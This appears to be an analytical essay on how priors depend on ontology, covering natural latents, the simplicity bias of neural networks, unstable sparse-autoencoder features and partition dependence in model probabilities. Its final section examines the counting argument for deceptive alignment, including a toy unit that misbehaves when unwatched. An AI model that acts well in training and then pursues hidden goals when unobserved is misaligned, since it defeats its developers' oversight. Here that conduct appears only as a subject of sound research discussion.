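Translating an exact natural latent also translates its probabilities. Each value of the latent corresponds to a set of possible values of X₁, so two agents that make the same predictions about X₁ must assign the same probability to each value of the latent. Their choice of ontology therefore can't affect these probabilities.

But the theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions, and agents with different priors usually don't. For example, before the first flip of a coin of unknown bias, an agent with a uniform prior gives a probability of 2/3 to the first two flips matching, while one with the Jeffreys prior gives 3/4. The theorem doesn't apply to these agents and can't be used to decide which of them is right. It also doesn't apply to agents that give different probabilities to "colourful" because they distinguish different numbers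 of colours.

Experience can bring agents' predictions closer together. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives one reason to expect this among capable agents. It considers an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals with a limited rate of failure. Suppose this agent must choose between the goal of seeing a certain action have a certain effect at most k times in n attempts and the goal of seeing it do so more than k times. A competent agent will tend to choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which its choice changes reveals roughly how probable the effect is. The paper proves that one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from such choices, up to a limited error. Two agents that are competent in the same environment must therefore implicitly agree about it, at least approximately. But the result applies to agents that already know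 their environment well, and approximate agreement may not be enough.

Wentworth and Lorell show in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that two agents can make similar predictions and still have very different natural latents. In their example, both agents consider the same two theories of a channel that carries a million bits. In one theory the output always equals the input, and in the other the output is random noise independent of the input. The first agent gives the noise theory a probability of 2^(−50), or about one in a quadrillion, and gives the copying theory the rest. The second agent has these probabilities reversed. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is very little for a channel of this size. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty, because it thinks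 the input and output almost certainly share no information.

Some commenters replied that such agents are not close in any ordinary sense, since they expect completely different outputs from the channel. One added that a little evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts drastically, as when an experiment decides between two theories of the brain. Both replies seem right, and they suggest that the Kullback divergence is a poor measure of agreement here. But the example still matters for priors, because the agents have the same theories and differ only in how probable they consider each one. In this case, their priors determine which concepts are natural for them.

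Wentworth and Lorell partly fixed this problem by constructing latents through resampling, which means drawing a new value for each part of the system given all the others. For the channel, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. A similar guarantee holds in general, but it weakens as the number of variables grows.

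Another result, from *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, can be used to find latents that do not depend on an agent's prior over its models. Suppose an investor averages several models of share prices, and "market conditions" is a natural latent for the average however the investor weights the models. Then it is also a natural latent for each model separately. If one of the models just produces random prices, "market conditions" fails this test, because there are no market conditions in that model. However, an agent cannot run the test on models it has not thought of.

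The agents must also agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. Suppose a screen has four lights in a square. One coin toss determines whether the top two lights are both on or both off, and a second toss does the same for the bottom two. If Alice compares the left half with the right half, each half shows the results of both tosses, so the natural latent contains two bits. Bob compares the top half with the bottom half, which are independent, so his natural latent is empty. Neither division is wrong. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind observations that are separated in space or time. This is a sensible choice, but an agent can make it only if it already describes the world in terms of space and time.

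Natural latents could still help people understand an AI system that already predicts as they do. If the system's latent mediates between certain future observations, and a human concept is redundant across those observations, people could in principle work out their concept from the latent without making the observations. However, *Natural Latents* notes that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining. The diamond in the vault is an example. If someone has tampered with the camera, the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the diamond's location is not redundant across the recordings, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can translate it.

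## What plays the part of a prior in a trained neural network?

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using many adjustable parameters. Developers usually give the parameters random values, then train the network by changing them in small steps that reduce its errors on a set of examples. Two things act like a prior, even though nobody lists hypotheses and assigns them probabilities. Before training, the random parameters make some functions (rules that turn inputs into outputs) more probable than others. After training, the network answers new questions with probabilities that depend partly on what it learned earlier. Both can change with how someone describes the possibilities.

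### From parameters to functions

Suppose a single unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. The parameters w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, and all 27 settings are equally probable. There are 16 possible functions from the inputs to the output, because each of the four input pairs can lead to 0 or 1.

If b is −1, the total exceeds 0 only when both weights and both inputs are 1. One of the nine settings with b = −1 therefore gives AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the other eight always output 0. Four of the nine settings with b = 0 have no positive weight, so they also always output 0. "Always 0" therefore has a probability of 12/27, or about 0.44, while AND has a probability of 1/27, or about 0.04.

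No setting of w₁, w₂ and b makes the unit compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR would need b to be at most 0, and w₁ + b and w₂ + b both to be above 0. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is also above 0, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Indifference over the 16 functions would give each of them, including XOR, a probability of 1/16.

A uniform distribution over parameters is therefore not uniform over functions, much as in the cube factory. But developers choose the distribution from which they draw a network's initial parameters, whereas nobody knows how the factory picks its cubes. The probabilities of the functions follow from a known random procedure, and only the choice of that procedure remains arbitrary.

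### A bias towards simple functions

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a larger version of this unit, with n inputs, no b, and weights that are as likely to be negative as positive. They proved that the number of input patterns, out of 2ⁿ, that make the unit output 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

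For example, suppose there are two inputs, with weights of sizes 3 and 1. The four combinations of signs are equally probable. The output is 1 for three input pairs if the weights are 3 and 1, for two if they are 3 and −1, for one if they are −3 and 1, and for none if they are −3 and −1.

With seven inputs there are 128 input patterns, so the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. Indifference over all 2¹²⁸ functions would give it a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Rathmanner and Hutter's urn example showed a similar gap between indifference over counts and indifference over sequences.

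A single unit can compute only a few of these functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, therefore studied networks with ten layers of 40 units, which can compute all of them. They drew 100 million random sets of parameters and recorded the function each produced. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a fixed order and applied a measure based on a standard compression method. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as it does under the Solomonoff prior.

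Complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Roughly 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability near 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they drew a network's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex ones.

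They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples. A learner that picked among these with equal probability did no better than chance on the test patterns, the same failure Huemer found in indifference over sequences. When the target function was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 did much better, and those with a standard deviation of 8 did significantly worse than that. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

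The initial distribution acts as a prior only if training works roughly like conditioning. To check this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the initial probability of each level of complexity by a term for how well functions at that level fit the examples. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that networks learned from 1,000 random starts, which is good evidence that training works this way for small networks on small problems. In larger networks that classified images, a wider initial distribution also reduced accuracy on new images, but the researchers could not calculate the full prediction. They think biases from the training method probably explain much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

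### Architecture and encoding as an ontology

The standard deviation mattered so much because these networks used the tanh function to turn each unit's total into its output. With ReLU, another common choice, changing the standard deviation barely affected the bias towards simple functions. For the 2019 threshold unit without b, it could not affect the bias at all, because multiplying every weight by the same positive factor never changes the sign of the total. Jaynes wanted priors that stay the same under a change in units of measurement, and whether a network's prior over functions has this property depends on its architecture.

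The encoding of the inputs matters too. Suppose the designer of the small threshold unit writes each input as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, and keeps the same 27 parameter settings.

| Function | Settings with inputs 0 and 1 | Settings with inputs −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Always 1 | 4 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 2 |
| NAND (the opposite of AND) | 0 | 1 |
| XOR and its opposite | 0 | 0 |
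| The other ten functions together | 10 | 17 |

The two encodings carry the same information, but the second halves the probability of "always 0" and doubles that of AND. The exact numbers, though not the general effect, depend on how the unit treats a total of exactly 0. Mingard and colleagues considered the same recoding for their unit with seven inputs and no b. Under the second encoding, reversing every input reverses the sign of the total, so the unit must output 1 for exactly half of the 128 patterns. The probability of "always 0" therefore falls from 1/128 to zero. In their experiments, adding layers rapidly reduced the difference between the two encodings, so a deep network's prior may depend less on this choice than a single unit's does.

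An encoding can also determine which concepts a network can compute. Suppose a single threshold unit has two inputs. One is 1 if an emerald is green and 0 if it is blue, and the other is 1 if someone first observes the emerald after today and 0 otherwise. An emerald is grue exactly when the two inputs differ, so "grue" is XOR, which the unit cannot compute. If the inputs are instead "grue" and "observed after today", the unit can compute "grue" by copying its first input, but "green" is now XOR, so the unit cannot compute it. A network with more layers can compute both concepts, but it may still give them different initial probabilities.

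Some architectures correspond to an explicit language. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-to-one match between certain two-layer networks and formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula joins cases with "or", where each case is a combination of inputs. XOR needs two cases, x₁ without x₂ and x₂ without x₁. The function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its seven inputs are 1 needs 64 cases, although a short program with a loop can compute it. If a network is biased towards short formulas in this language, that function will count as complex for the network, but it would count as simple under a prior based on ordinary programs.

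### How concepts change during training

A network's architecture and input encoding usually stay fixed during training, but the features it uses to process its inputs change. Bayazit and colleagues tracked when features appeared and vanished. To measure how much a feature mattered, they estimated how far switching it off would reduce a model's preference for correct verb forms, and compared the effect at different stages.

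In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), then stayed stable up to 286 billion. But one feature that detects compound nouns, particularly in scientific writing, had essentially all of its estimated effect at 4 billion tokens and almost none at 1 billion or 286 billion. Another, which detects prepositions, had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. In another model, OLMo, internal activity kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly levelled off at 33 billion.

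*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that models generally learn surface patterns before more abstract features, as Pythia and BLOOM did. Even after a feature's meaning has settled, the direction in the network's activity that represents it drifts for a while, so a detector built for one stage works less well at another. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a similar case, in which behaviour settles but the neurons that produce it keep changing.

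This kind of drift resembles a reparametrization, since the concept stays the same while its internal representation changes. The appearance or disappearance of a feature is closer to a refinement or regrouping. But none of these studies measured whether a new feature changes the probability the model assigns to an outcome it could already represent. Ordinary training makes this hard to measure because every step that changes the features also supplies new examples, so new concepts and new evidence arrive together, as they did for Piermont's patient. A direct test would have to give a model a finer distinction without giving it evidence about how common the finer categories are.

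### Do networks settle on the same concepts?

Researchers often look for a network's concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to represent the first network's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the list of features were unique, one could treat it as the network's ontology.

Sparse autoencoders do not find a unique set of features in a network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to break down a network's activity, but not a complete list of what the network uses.

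Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find more agreement between runs than these lists of features show. The features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. Most of the others respond to rare surface forms and matter little individually. Together, though, they reflect regions of activity that appear in every run but are divided into features differently each time.

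This instability comes from the tool, since the network under study is the same each time. But it means that giving equal probability to every feature does not produce a neutral prior. If one run divides a region into three features and another into five, the region's share of the probability depends on a random starting value.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary of features to describe four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate dictionaries did. For the same piece of text, an average of about 59 of each model's 128 strongest features were common to all four models. Feature strengths correlated across models 1.8 times as highly as when the researchers trained features separately and matched them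 afterwards.

Some of this agreement comes from the training method, which rewards a dictionary for reconstructing one model's activity from another's features. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and attached new models to it. Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from a different laboratory, fitted the frozen dictionary about as well as a dictionary made specially for it. This is a stronger test, although the component connecting the new model also learned from the features the original models selected. The functions of features matched less closely across models than their meanings did. Scores for how features relate to a model's inputs and outputs had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48.

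These results suggest that models trained on similar text develop partly translatable concepts. The theory of natural latents describes the ideal case of this. The results do not show that the models give those concepts the same probabilities. Ben and Cora had identical concepts for the animals in the snow and still disagreed about the fox. The shared dictionary would also be a poor basis for indifference, because it has two features for the word "United" and the word would be counted twice.

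### Does the list of options change the probabilities?

The probabilities people assign depend on how the outcomes are listed, which psychologists call partition dependence. In 2005 experiments, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people who divide probability among listed outcomes lean towards equal shares, so splitting one outcome into several tends to raise its total probability. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) gives a related example. People give a higher probability to "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" than to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday". The statements mean the same, but the first suggests two cases (Sunday or not Sunday) and the second suggests seven, so treating the cases as equally likely would give 1/2 for the first and 1/7 for the second.

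Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested for a similar effect in vision decision models, which answer multiple-choice questions about images by giving each option a probability. For a question about where a guitar was relative to a dog, the options were "upper left", "bottom right" and "center", and the model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. With the first two merged into one option, the model gave that option 0.31 and chose "center" instead.

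This was an extreme case of a general pattern. Across 1,050 questions, the smallest model gave merged options an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the total it gave their parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most probable part had received as a separate option, which is impossible if the probabilities are consistent. The average shortfall was about 9 points in three larger models and 5.4 points in the largest, which has 26 billion parameters.

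A pull towards equal shares would produce an error in this direction. Equal shares give two of three separate options 2/3 in total, but only 1/2 once they are merged. This cannot explain the guitar example, though, because any mixture of the model's original answer with equal shares would have given the merged option at least 1/2. Noh and colleagues found that an average of the parts' strengths predicted the strength of the merged option better than their sum did. For example, if A has a strength of 0.64 and B has 0.04, the sum is 0.68, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.16. The model may be judging "A or B" as a description that is partly wrong.

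The experiment also included a simple form of expansion, in which the researchers added an unrelated option from another question. The smallest model's relative probabilities for the original options shifted by 5.5 points on average, about as much as when the researchers only reordered the options. So the model came fairly close to keeping the old ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But the new option was always irrelevant, so this does not show how a model would react to a serious possibility it had not considered.

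General language models have similar problems. Noh and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-Instruct models, which handle both text and images, using the probabilities the models gave to each option's letter. Between 23% and 31% of merged options got a probability at least 5 points lower than that of their most probable part.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, kept the list of outcomes fixed and varied the question. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked about each label separately. A consistent model's three probabilities would add up to 1. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, they added up to 1.14 on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, they added up to 0.71 when calculated from the first token of its answer. Both models also gave "X or Y" a lower probability than the sum of their separate probabilities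 for X and Y, by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen.

People show the same excess as Jev when they judge three or more exclusive outcomes separately. But people also tend to raise a probability when someone spells out the cases it covers, whereas both models gave "X or Y" a lower probability than "not Z", even though every question stated that exactly one of the three labels applied.

The result for Qwen also depended on how the researchers obtained its probabilities. Its probabilities for a label and the label's negation added up to 0.74 on average when calculated from the first token, and to 1.05 when the model wrote them out as numbers. The written answers were also coarse, with 70% of them either 0.95 or 0.05. It is therefore hard to identify one set of probabilities as the model's belief, let alone as its prior. Neither study asked a language model to write out probabilities for the same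 outcomes first separately and then merged, which would be the closest counterpart to Fox and Clemen's experiments.

Both studies measured probabilities after a model had seen an image or a text, so they do not isolate its prior. If the errors came from an ignorance prior, they should be larger where the model knows less. Jev fits this prediction. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.142 when it was unsure and by 0.018 when it was confident. The smallest vision model fits it less well, with an average shortfall of 12.2 points on questions it answered wrongly and 11.0 on those it answered correctly.

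Training can reduce the inconsistency. Ordinary training on correct answers raised the smallest vision model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but left merged options 12.3 points short. Noh and colleagues then trained it on regrouped versions of each question, using one set of target probabilities for the original options and giving each merged option the sum of its parts' targets. The average distance between its answers to the original and regrouped questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 14.8 to 5.8, with no loss of accuracy.

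This method carries one distribution over to every coarser description, which is always possible. But 70% of the target comes from the untrained model's answer to the original question, and the rest comes from the correct label. If the original question had used a different list, the model would have learned to agree with a different answer. The training makes a model's probabilities consistent across lists, but it still uses one list as the standard.

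### Counting goals, functions or parameters

A dispute about the goals of future AI systems depends on the same choice. Some people worry that a system might behave well in training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. One argument for expecting this is based on counting goals. An honest system needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing what its developers intend, but a deceptive system could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to perform well until training ends. Because far more goals lead to deception than to honesty, proponents conclude that training will probably produce a deceptive system.

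Critics reply that this applies the principle of indifference to goals without any reason to treat goals as the equally probable cases. A similar count would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Almost all of the 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit half of a table of 128 outputs do badly on the other half, yet trained networks often find functions that do well on it. Critics accept indifference when a purpose determines which cases to count. For example, a detective who wants to avoid convicting an innocent person has a reason to count suspects. Critics see no comparable reason to prefer one way of counting goals.

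Defenders answer that this objection applies only to counting functions. One can instead count the parameter settings that lead to each result, or give more weight to results with shorter descriptions. If many deceptive goals are simple to represent, they could occupy a large share of the parameter settings that do well in training.

The small threshold unit shows how much the choice matters. Suppose x₁ is 1 when nobody is watching the unit, x₂ is 1 when it would gain from misbehaving, and an output of 1 means it misbehaves. Training leaves out the case where both inputs are 1, and the unit learns to output 0 in the other three cases. Two functions fit this training, "always 0", which never misbehaves, and AND, which misbehaves in the case that training left out. Suppose one goal would lead to "always 0" and ten goals would lead to AND.

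| What gets equal probability | Probability that the unit misbehaves in the untested case |
|---|---|
| Goals | 10/11 |
| Functions | 1/2 |
| Parameter settings, with inputs 0 and 1 | 1/13 |
| Parameter settings, with inputs −1 and 1 | 1/4 |

In the experiments on simple functions, counting parameter settings predicted what small networks learned, so the critics are right that the number of possible goals is not evidence by itself. But deception may still be probable, because a large model could have many parameter settings that lead to it. To find out, someone would have to estimate how much of the parameter space each kind of goal occupies and how training moves through that space. Mingard and colleagues could do something similar for functions of seven binary inputs because they could list every output in a table, but no such table exists for the goals of a large language model.
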